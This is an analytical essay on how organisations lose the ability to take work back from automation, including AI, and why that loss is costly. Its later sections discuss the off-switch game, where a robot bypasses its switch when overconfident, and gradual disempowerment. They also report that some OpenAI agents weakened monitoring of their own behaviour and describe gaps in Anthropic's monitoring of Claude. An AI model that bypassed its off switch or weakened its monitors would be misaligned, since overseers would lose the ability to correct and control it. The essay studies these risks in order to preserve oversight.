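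Most of these results make sense if AI helps people learn when it explains things and hinders them when it does the work for them. The best test is a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, also in Riva and colleagues' review. Students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor got 48 per cent higher grades in practice, then scored 17 per cent lower than other students in an exam without it. A tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this harm. The researchers chose which tutor students got, so the result doesn't depend on keener students choosing to ask for hints.

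*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had reached elite contests. This may be because strong programmers use AI in ways that help them learn, or because the contests, which ban AI, screened out people who depended on it.

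### Three kinds of skill loss

An organisation can lose a skill because its experts get out of practice, its newcomers never learn it, or the last people who could teach it retire.

Experts can lose some mental skills within months, but they usually regain them quickly. People relearn things faster than they first learned them, as Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in the 1880s by memorising lists of nonsense syllables. Refresher training works for these experts because they retain much of their knowledge and have a teacher to help them recover it.

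Newcomers who never learned the skill need the full training rather than a refresher. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Suppose each employee at a firm stays for 20 years, equal numbers join and leave every year, and the firm stops teaching recruits to work by hand. After five years, three-quarters of the staff can still work by hand, and after ten years only half can.

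Managers may not notice the loss of skill because the machine keeps output high. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that current data on AI use show much more about how people apply existing skills than about whether they are learning new ones.

After 20 years the firm has nobody left who can do the work by hand. Refresher training can't fix this because it needs someone who can demonstrate the work and spot a learner's mistakes. If another organisation kept the skill, the firm can borrow a teacher from it, as the US Naval Academy did for celestial navigation. Otherwise people have to rediscover how to do the work from old records and by experiment.

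The US government had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of how workers had made it in the 1980s, and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. Engineers tried to recreate the old process, but the new material had problems. They eventually found that the original had depended on an impurity, which their modern cleaning process removed. The earlier workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even a retired expert might not have been able to explain what was wrong. Automation didn't cause this loss, but a firm that let a machine do a job for 20 years could lose knowledge in the same way.

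### How much practice keeps a skill alive?

How often people need to practice depends on the skill. Under the US rules that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight, as long as they carry no passengers. They can go only six months if they want to fly on instruments, which is mentally harder. These are legal minimums, so a pilot who meets them may still be rusty.

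In a 2019 experiment, Anderson and colleagues had hospital staff practise cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) every one, three, six or 12 months. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly performed excellent CPR, compared with 26, 21 and 15 per cent at the longer intervals. The monthly group had only 26 people at the end, while each of the others had nearly 50, so some of its less committed members may have dropped out. Even so, most people who practised yearly fell short of excellent CPR.

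What people practise also matters. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. Their training may have covered only a few familiar faults. Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or else giving them simulator time. A very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people who must react quickly and accurately need a realistic one. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general ways of working out what is wrong.

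Telling staff to practise without the machine doesn't ensure that they will. In an early trial run of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35 per cent of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. A drill therefore has to remove the automation, and it should end with a test. If the employer tests staff three, six and 12 months after training, it can see when their skills drop below what the job requires and schedule future practice before that point.

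An organisation with a limited training budget also has to decide how many people should practise. If it can afford 96 practice sessions a year, it could train 96 people once each or eight people every month. If they did as well as the CPR trainees, the group of 96 would include about 14 excellent performers and the group of eight about five. But a person called at random from the group in an emergency would be excellent 15 per cent of the time in the larger group and 58 per cent in the smaller one. The small team is therefore better when one competent person must act within minutes, provided that someone from the team is always on duty. An organisation that needs many people to work by hand for weeks, as Ukraine's electricity companies did, is better off with the larger group.

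## When does giving up override become hard to reverse?

A firm that has stopped teaching people to work by hand can start again, but each year it waits, it has fewer people who can teach. The firm also learns more each year about how well its automation works. Anyone deciding whether to drop a manual fallback therefore has to weigh an immediate saving against the chance that they might lose the choice later, when they would be better informed. Economists developed a way to weigh such tradeoffs in the 1970s, in debates about wild land.

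### Why comparing averages favours the irreversible choice

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who can develop a piece of land now or leave it alone. Nobody can undo the development, but people will later know more about what the untouched land was worth. A planner who ignores this and compares the expected value of each choice will develop too readily, because the comparison omits the value of keeping both choices open by leaving the land alone. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

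The same reasoning applies to a fallback. Suppose dropping it saves a firm 10 in each of two periods. The automation has a 10 per cent chance of proving bad in the second period, which would cost the firm 200 without a fallback and 20 with one. The firm can't rebuild the fallback after dropping it, but will find out at the start of the second period whether the automation is bad.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
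|---|---|---|
| Drop the fallback now | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 200 | 0 |
| Keep it for ever | −0.1 × 20 | −2 |
| Keep it for one period, then decide | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |

Waiting one period before deciding whether to drop the fallback is better than dropping it now or keeping it forever. The firm still has the fallback in the one case in ten where the automation turns out badly, and drops it one period late in the other nine. A manager who compares only dropping it now with keeping it forever will drop it and miss the better option.

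Economists call the value of waiting for information quasi-option value, or simply option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, define it as the difference between what keeping the choice open is worth to someone who will use the new information and what it is worth to someone who won't. Here the difference is 7 − (−2) = 9. They treat it as a tax on the irreversible choice. If the manager subtracts this tax from the value of dropping the fallback, that value falls from 0 to −9, and keeping the fallback looks better even at −2. A manager who already includes the later decision in the calculation, as in the table's last row, doesn't need the tax.

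Option value is sometimes too small to change the decision. If the chance of bad automation were 5 per cent, dropping the fallback now would be worth 10 and waiting only 8.5. The two choices are worth the same when the chance is just under 6 per cent. The manager who ignores new information would drop the fallback at any chance below about 11 per cent, so the error changes the decision only in the narrow range between 6 and 11 per cent. But a firm that has run a new system for a year or two may well be unable to tell whether its chance of a serious failure is 5 per cent or 10.

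Most firms can rebuild a fallback if they pay enough. Suppose this firm could rebuild its fallback at the start of the second period, before any harm, at a cost of *K*. Dropping the fallback now would then be worth 17 − 0.1*K*, which is better than waiting if *K* is below 100, or ten times the saving per period. If *K* were between 100 and 170, the firm would rebuild if the automation proved bad, but it would have done better to keep the fallback at the start. Rebuilding would prevent 180 of harm but give up the second period's saving of 10, so it would not be worthwhile if *K* were above 170. The firm would then keep the bad system, and the loss of the fallback would be permanent even though engineers could still rebuild it.

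### When waiting teaches nothing

Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that waiting has value only if people learn something in the meantime. OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise says that waiting has no value when nobody can resolve the ignorance. If the firm in the example had no more information for its second decision than for its first, keeping the fallback would be worth −2 and dropping it 0, so it should drop the fallback at once.

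A more serious objection is that people may learn about an irreversible step only by taking it. A. Myrick Freeman raised this in 1984, and Fisher and Hanemann accepted that it strengthens the case for taking at least part of the step. Their example was oil off the coast of California, where a company drills exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. They thought environmental questions were usually different, since biologists can, for example, study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down.

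A firm can learn most of what it needs to know about automation by running it with the fallback still in place. Waymo built its safety record in cars that still had steering wheels, though nobody was using them. It is harder to find out how much the fallback itself contributes, because experienced staff may be correcting small faults that never reach the records. Researchers could measure what the New York Stock Exchange's floor traders added only because the exchange sent them home in 2020. The exchange kept the floor and brought the traders back, so it got this information without losing the option of using them. A firm can likewise suspend a fallback for a few months before removing it permanently.

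If a suspension isn't possible, the firm can drop the fallback at one site first. Suppose the firm in the example has ten identical sites and can learn whether the automation is bad only by working without a fallback. Dropping it at one site is worth 0 on average, as before. The firm can then decide about the other nine knowing whether the automation is bad, so they are worth nine-tenths of 7, or 6.3. It gets 90 per cent of the value of waiting while exposing only a tenth of its business to the larger loss.

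This works only if one site shows what would happen at all ten. Fisher and Hanemann stressed that the right amount of development depends on how quickly information comes in. A pilot with 20 robotaxis would show how the cars handle dark traffic lights, but not what happens when a thousand of them request help in the same minute. Faults that appear only at full scale are the hardest to learn about safely, and a successful pilot may make people too confident that no such faults exist.

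Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, applies the argument about learning by doing to AI. If regulators learn about harms only from real use, adopting AI sooner will generally reveal those harms sooner. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples of harms that are hard to assess without releasing a product. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, instead studied a society that learns about the risks over time, and found that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster. They also found that if the possible damage grows in proportion to productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly.

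The two papers disagree about how fast to adopt AI, but neither offers a reason to give up the ability to take work back from it. Gans's case for fast adoption is stronger when people can reverse it. A regulator who accepted that case could let firms use a system widely and still require them to keep a fallback until its results were known.

Delaying the removal of a fallback also has drawbacks. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who delay a good action often lose much of its value and sometimes miss the chance to take it. With fallbacks, the loss is usually a year's running costs, because a firm that keeps its manual desk this year can close it next year. A carmaker could lose more, because once it has tooled a factory to fit steering wheels, it may not be able to leave them out cheaply until the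 next model.

### Why people don't switch back when the reason has gone

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck studied irreversible choices by firms, most fully in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the facts that, for most investments, a firm can't get its money back and can delay the decision. Economists can use these facts to explain hysteresis, in which an effect persists after its cause has gone.

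Suppose a firm pays 50 to switch from manual work to automation and would pay another 50 to switch back. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, either switch has to save at least 5 a year to be worth making. Wages rise until automation is 8 a year cheaper, and the firm switches. Wages then fall until the two methods cost the same. The firm stays automated, because going back would cost 50 and save nothing. It will return to manual work only if doing so would save more than 5 a year.

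Uncertainty makes the firm even slower to go back. Suppose restoring a fallback costs 100 and would prevent harm worth 12 this year. From next year, it would prevent 20 a year if outages become common and 4 a year if they don't, with equal probability. Restoring it now is worth 32 on average, net of its cost. But waiting a year and then restoring it only if outages have become common is worth about 55. The firm will therefore wait, even though restoring the fallback now is worth more than it costs. If next year is just as uncertain, the firm may wait again.

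Uncertainty gives a firm a reason to keep its fallback, but once the fallback is gone, it also gives the firm a reason to delay rebuilding it. Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value was the same quantity as Arrow and Fisher's. Other economists later disputed how far the two coincide, but both favor whatever is already in place. The American government's long indecision over a successor to Loran fits this pattern. Officials could always learn more about the threat to GPS by waiting another year, and no single year's delay seemed likely to do much harm. Budget politics may explain the delay equally well, because Congress repeatedly asked for a backup without funding one.

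### Lock-in and the argument over keyboards

Hysteresis can affect a single firm, whereas lock-in often involves many people, each of whom would switch if the others did. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models buyers choosing between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them.

Suppose half of buyers prefer machine A and half prefer machine B. Each buyer values their preferred machine at 10 and the other at 8, plus 1 for each person who has already bought that machine. The buyers arrive in random order. If A happens to get three buyers ahead, everyone who arrives after that buys A, even those who prefer B, because A's lead is worth 3 to them and their preference is worth only 2. Machine B might have been better with the same number of users, but nobody will find out. Arthur concluded that such a market is hard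 to predict and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily shift it.

Paul David made the idea of lock-in famous in 1985 with the history of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. David argued that this kept a faster layout, patented by August Dvorak in 1936, from replacing QWERTY. But Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that QWERTY was an efficient design from the start, which makes it a poor standard example of lock-in.

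Even if the Dvorak keyboard is slightly faster, typists may be right not to switch. Three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited put its advantage at between about 2 and 6 per cent. Someone who types for two hours a day and becomes 4 per cent faster saves less than five minutes a day. If retraining takes 100 hours, that person needs about five years of working days to recover that time. A critic who claims that people are locked in to a mistake has to show that the benefits of the alternative outweigh the time, effort and money needed to switch.

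By that test, few automated systems have locked their users in. Building owners haven't brought back lift operators because almost nobody would gain from it. Exchanges keep their computers mainly because trading on them is cheaper. The critics are therefore right that a technology's survival is weak evidence of lock-in, but they haven't refuted the mechanism Arthur described. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, gives railway gauges as a clearer example, because a railway gains from using the same gauge as the lines it connects to.

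Britain's eLoran plan faces a similar problem, because its signal and receivers are of little use without each other. A fallback that thousands of people must adopt together is therefore harder to restore than one a single owner can switch back on.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the same difficulty for whole societies in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people could easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", according to a passage Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the knowledge comes late because a new technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after it is widely used.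 By then other technologies depend on it, so changing it means changing many of them too.

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, since he didn't think better forecasting would solve this problem. He called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision the control cost. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less if they have to abandon them.

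Rebuild time includes only the time it takes to fix a problem, and being slow to discover the problem can be worse. A county can replace a paperless voting machine in a year or two, but it may never learn that the machine gave a wrong result.

Collingridge identified four warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. These also describe fallbacks that are hard to rebuild. Loran had all four, while a pencil and a ballot box have none. But the signs describe only the equipment, so they don't cover cases where the equipment is simple and everything around it has changed. A trading pit was only a room with steps, yet no exchange could now replace its computers with one.

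Another of Collingridge's ideas, which he called the hedging circle, explains some of that change. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build generous supply to be safe. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, and the forecast comes true. Similarly, in financial markets, faster computers made trading cheaper, which increased the volume, and the larger volume made the computers indispensable.

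Genus and Stirling note that some critics accuse Collingridge of separating technology too sharply from society. They also note that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a decision. This omission matters for fallbacks such as a robotaxi's steering wheel, which mostly benefits people other than the company that pays for it.

The dilemma also has exceptions. Nine in ten Dutch voters were using voting machines when hackers exposed the machines' weaknesses, yet the country went back to voting by pencil within two years. In the case of Loran, better knowledge early on wouldn't have helped much, because American officials already had expert advice against closing it and closed it anyway.

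### How much harm a slow rebuild does

A slow rebuild does no harm until the automation fails, and little harm if the failure is short. A simple formula shows how much difference it makes:

days of harm = max(0, min(outage length, rebuild time) − grace period)

The service is down until the automation recovers or people rebuild the fallback, whichever comes first. Serious harm begins if the service is still down when the grace period ends. Suppose the automation is out for ten days and the grace period is two days. If people can rebuild the fallback in one day, there is no serious harm. If they need 30 days, the automation recovers first, after eight days of serious harm.

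With the same two-day grace period, other outages give these results:

| Length of outage | Days of harm with a 1-day rebuild | Days of harm with a 30-day rebuild | Days of harm with a 365-day rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 days | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 60 days | 0 | 28 | 58 |

In the ten-day outage, an organisation that had spent money to cut its fallback's rebuild time from a year to a month would gain nothing, because the spending only helps in outages longer than a month. If ten days is the longest outage it expects, it should either aim for a rebuild time of two days or less or not spend the money.

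The formula assumes that people start rebuilding when the outage begins and that nothing works until they finish. If they start as soon as they are warned of an outage, they can subtract the days of warning from the rebuild time. Some operations may also keep running. When hackers encrypted Norsk Hydro's computers, some plants ran at nearly full output while one unit almost stopped, so the company would have needed a separate calculation for each. The formula also counts all days of harm equally, but a hospital would want to give later days more weight, because patients who can manage without a medicine for three days may die after ten.

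### Six thresholds, and cases that contradict them

Restoring manual control was slow or impossible after one or more of six changes. Several often happened together, so the cases can't show how much each one contributed. But for each change, there are other cases where people overcame it or worked around it, and these exceptions help explain when the change matters.

**Scrapping the old equipment can make override hard to restore.** The US Navy needed almost four years after the McCain collision to get physical throttles working on its first refitted destroyer, while Amsterdam replaced its voting machines with red pencils in three weeks. The loss is serious if the equipment is specialised and nobody else makes it, but very small if any shop sells a substitute.

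**Giving up override becomes harder to reverse once the last skilled people have gone.** American engineers struggled to make Fogbank again after the workers who knew the process had left. But the Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation 17 years after dropping its full course, using materials from a teacher at another academy. Losing the last expert anywhere therefore matters more than losing the last one in a single organization. A firm can't tell from its own staff list whether experts remain elsewhere. If every firm in an industry automates in the same decade and counts on hiring from the others, they may all run out of experts together.

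**There is too much work for people to do by hand.** Volume rules out manual work most firmly when people can't divide the work or postpone it. Georgia's counties counted five million paper ballots by hand in less than a week because they could divide the ballots among thousands of people who didn't have to react to one another, and the state could wait a few days for the result. CME's customers now trade far more contracts a day than people in pits could handle, and traders in a futures market all need the current price at the same moment.

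**Giving up override becomes hard to reverse when people have adapted the surroundings to the automation.** A pit trader today would lose money to anyone with a faster price from another market. When hackers disabled the tills at Coop's Swedish shops, customers with cash couldn't spend it there. But firefighters regained manual control of lifts, even though engineers had designed office towers around automatic ones, because only one lift at a time had to change. Pit trading would need every other market to slow down, which a single trader can't bring about.

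**A temporary permission has become permanent.** American regulators can revoke Zoox's exemption, but once they have removed the brake-pedal requirement for every driverless car, they would need a new rule to restore it. Permissions with no expiry date can still be ended quickly, as when Germany's constitutional court ended the use of voting machines with one judgment. Long-standing ones can be ended too. The FAA had let pilots fly some Citation jets alone for 40 years when it ended the exemption. Whether some authority can act quickly and whether the people affected can comply matter more than a permission's expiry date or age. German towns already had paper ballots and Citation owners had an empty seat for a second pilot, but the owner of a car without a brake pedal would have no such easy way to comply.

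**Someone else holds the power to reverse the decision.** Britain lost its eLoran service for ships when France and Norway closed their stations, and the owner of a Cybercab can't drive it if Tesla withdraws the software. Dutch campaigners had no power over voting machines either, but they got what they wanted by persuading a government that answered to voters. Investors couldn't restart the New York Stock Exchange when it failed in July 2015, but most had little need to because they could trade the same shares elsewhere. Depending on someone else is therefore most dangerous for people who can neither influence that party nor switch to another.

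Some of these changes are easy to notice because they leave a record, such as the invoice for scrapping a machine or the date of a permanent rule. Changes in the volume of work and the fallback's surroundings are harder to notice because they are gradual and often result from decisions by people who have never heard of the fallback. Suppose a team could handle 100 jobs a day by hand, and 40 essential jobs arrive each day. If essential work grows by 20 per cent a year, it will exceed the team's capacity in the sixth year. If the team also loses a tenth of its capacity each year through retirement and lack of practice, this will happen in the fourth year.

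## What carries over to advanced AI, and what does not?

AI companies have handed much of their own work to AI and publish figures on it, so they make a good test of the six thresholds. Before February 2025, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote only a few per cent of the code that the company's engineers added to its software. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 per cent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's share passed 90 per cent in September, citing documents that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public.

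### Can people still do the work, check it or stop it?

Anthropic's engineers could still write code by hand, because most of them did so until recently. They are getting out of practice, though, and by June 2026 one employee hadn't written any code for about five months. According to the October filing, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level, so the same people working at their 2024 speed would produce about 2 per cent as much. That figure exaggerates the loss, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Anthropic also built its earlier models at the 2024 pace, so going back to manual coding would slow the company greatly but wouldn't close it.

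Checking the code is harder than it was a few months ago. Suppose an engineer reads code ten times as fast as they write it. In the second quarter of 2026, when output was eight times the 2024 level, they could have read each day's code in 80 per cent of a working day. At 45 times the 2024 level, reading it takes four and a half days. Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change, and found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that led to past incidents on its website. Claude's review is therefore useful, but it would have missed most of those bugs.

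Stopping is the easiest of the three, since halting a research project harms nobody that day, but competition discourages it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to slow down, but Mowshowitz's reading is that Anthropic won't do so alone.

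In September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research and development, including work other than coding, is done by AI. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the estimate, adds that Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it entirely alone.

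People led nearly all of this work in February, so they could probably take it back within weeks, at a slower pace, but they are less able to check it. Automated monitors blocked more than 20,000 of the billion or so decisions that Claude agents made in August. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. That may be enough if the software ranks the transcripts well, but the people reading them may never find out if it doesn't. The 26 per cent figure has a similar weakness, because Claude studied how employees did each kind of task and a separate copy of Claude graded the results.

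Outsiders can check even less. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, to keep it from competitors.

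Anthropic's coding has crossed only one of the six thresholds clearly:

| Change that makes override hard to restore | Anthropic's coding in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People have scrapped the old equipment | No |
| The last skilled people have gone | No, but many are out of practice |
| There is too much work to do by hand | Yes at present output, no at the 2024 level |
| The surroundings have adapted | Partly, as engineers would have to maintain code that Claude wrote |
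| A temporary permission has become permanent | No, managers can withdraw it |
| Someone else can block a reversal | No for Anthropic, yes for customers who rent Claude |

The fourth row may matter most in a few years. Engineers who go back to writing code by hand will have to repair software they didn't write and may not understand. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they've been doing. A firm that rents Claude has a different problem, because it can't keep the model running if Anthropic withdraws it. The firm is still better off than a Cybercab owner, since it can usually switch to another company's model.

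### When every organisation changes at once

Many institutions that restored a fallback got help from another institution that had kept one. The US Naval Academy borrowed teaching materials from another academy, and Georgia's election officials could learn from Virginia's. With advanced AI, there may be no such institution left to help, because one product can do the work of programmers, translators and analysts, and every employer can buy it in the same year.

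Suppose ten firms each have a 50 per cent chance of giving up a manual skill. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten give it up is about one in 1,000. If they all respond to the same price cut by the same AI company, that chance could be close to 50 per cent.

Workers may also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect AI to take over a job, neither they nor their employers want to pay for years of training. Rebuilding a lost skill also requires people with other skills. The US Navy needed programmers, shipyard workers and instructors to put throttles back on its destroyers. If AI had been doing all of those jobs when it failed, the Navy would have had to rebuild those skills too.

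But some neighbours will probably keep the old methods, if only because they are slow to change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds. An organisation can also use a second AI model as its fallback, much as an exchange uses a second data centre, if the two models don't share the same faults. AI could also teach people a lost skill if somebody had written it down, but it couldn't have helped much with Fogbank, whose makers never knew which impurity mattered.

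### The off-switch game

A lift's stop switch works the same way whatever the lift is doing, but an AI agent that plans ahead may treat its off switch as an obstacle to finishing its task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when such an agent would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

In their game, a robot is considering an action that may help or harm a human. It can act at once, bypassing the switch. It can turn itself off. Or it can defer, which means telling the human what it plans and waiting while they either allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10, and the human knows which:

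| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2 |
| Turn itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. As with option value, the gain comes from getting better information before committing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with this goal never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

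The gain from deferring disappears if the robot is certain. A robot that is sure the action is worth 10 expects the human to allow it, so deferring is also worth 10. If the human mistakenly presses the switch one time in 20, deferring is worth only 9.5, and the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

Human error also weakens the case for deferring when the robot is unsure. Let *p* be the robot's confidence that the action is good, and *e* the human's chance of choosing wrongly in either direction. Acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*). For a robot that leans towards acting, deferring is therefore better only if *e* < 1 − *p*, meaning that the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be if it acts. A robot that is 60 per cent confident should defer to anyone who errs less than 40 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent confidence that threshold falls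 to 1 per cent.

Sometimes the robot would be right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. Airbus's hard limits rest on similar reasoning. The danger is an overconfident machine. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and a blocked one 0. A robot is 99 per cent confident that its actions are good, but only 60 per cent of them are, and the human misjudges 5 per cent of them. The robot would calculate that it should act without deferring, but acting would be worth only 2 on average, compared with 5.5 for deferring.

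Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot that is too uncertain will defer but will be too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that must estimate what the human wants from what they say. If the human is fallible, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

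The game also assumes that the robot aims at what is good for people, which is the hardest part to achieve. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If it had another, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. The theorem is therefore a good argument for building uncertainty into machines, but it doesn't show whether a particular AI system will accept being stopped. People have to find that out by testing and watching the system. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own behaviour while carrying out routine instructions.

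AI can also make human override less likely without resisting it. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT when it launched a successor. Users who had grown attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The withdrawal wasn't needed for safety, but a company that wanted to withdraw a harmful model could face the same protests.

People can also lose the ability to override an AI system because they lack the information to know when to step in. At Anthropic, Claude writes code, reviews it and grades how well Claude did. Suppose an AI model makes an error in 1 per cent of its tasks, and a reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the writer's, 0.1 per cent of tasks end up with an undetected error. If half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, it misses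 all of those and 10 per cent of the rest, and the figure rises to 0.55 per cent. People who rely on the reviewer would then see fewer reasons to step in than there are.

### Gradual disempowerment

Each employer could keep a working off switch and people might still lose control of what the economy and the government do. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this in six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
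2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Harm spreads from one system to another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against rules that would protect them.
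6. If all of these systems drift in the same direction, people may end up unable to influence them or even to secure what they need to live.

The second step is the least familiar, and New York's lift operators illustrate it well. Their 1945 strike worked because the city's offices depended on them. Once the lifts were automatic, a strike would not have disrupted the offices, so nobody had to take away the operators' right to strike.

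Kulveit and colleagues think the same could happen to citizens in general. Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from people's work. If a quarter of them strike, it loses 20 per cent of its revenue. If AI then does most of the work and people's share of revenue falls to 20 per cent, the same strike costs the government only 5 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and need their citizens' consent less. Police and soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces wouldn't need their cooperation.

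The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People wouldn't starve, but they may come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this only shifts the burden from the economy to politics.

In this account, people give up control gradually, without any single decision to do so. Each firm lets AI do a little more because its competitors do, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. Of the six thresholds, this process most resembles a gradual change in a fallback's surroundings, but here the surroundings are the whole of society, so a drill at one company would not reveal the problem.

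The argument is weakest where it infers that people who lose economic power will also lose political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote and governments court them, though they also have working relatives and fellow citizens who expect to retire one day. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was already one when it found the oil. These examples suggest that strong institutions can outlast people's economic usefulness for a time, but they can't show what would happen if hardly anyone were economically useful.

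Jedlička objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out protest, conflict and changes of mind. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. The earlier cases partly support him. Dutch campaigners got rid of their country's voting machines, and Swedish pensioners helped win a law that protects access to cash.

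Jedlička overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether governments and voters would push back, and they explain why that resistance might fail, though they give no evidence that it usually does. Jedlička's own view isn't very reassuring either, since he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict before the technology arrives. A backlash can also come too late. If people decide in 2040 that they want human judges back, there may be too few lawyers who still know how to reason through a case.

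### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out a different view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI gradually and can stay in control of it through familiar institutions. They still think AI is important, and compare it to electricity.

They distinguish between what an AI model can do, what people have built with it, and how many people have changed their work to use it. Changing how people work takes longest. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and regulators want evidence first.

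Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of an AI system without reading everything it produces. Engineers can limit what the system can access, audit samples of its work and add circuit breakers, as stock exchanges did. Many jobs would then consist of directing and supervising AI. They point out that competition doesn't always reward carelessness. Among driverless-car companies, Waymo grew while Cruise lost its permits after a serious crash and later closed.

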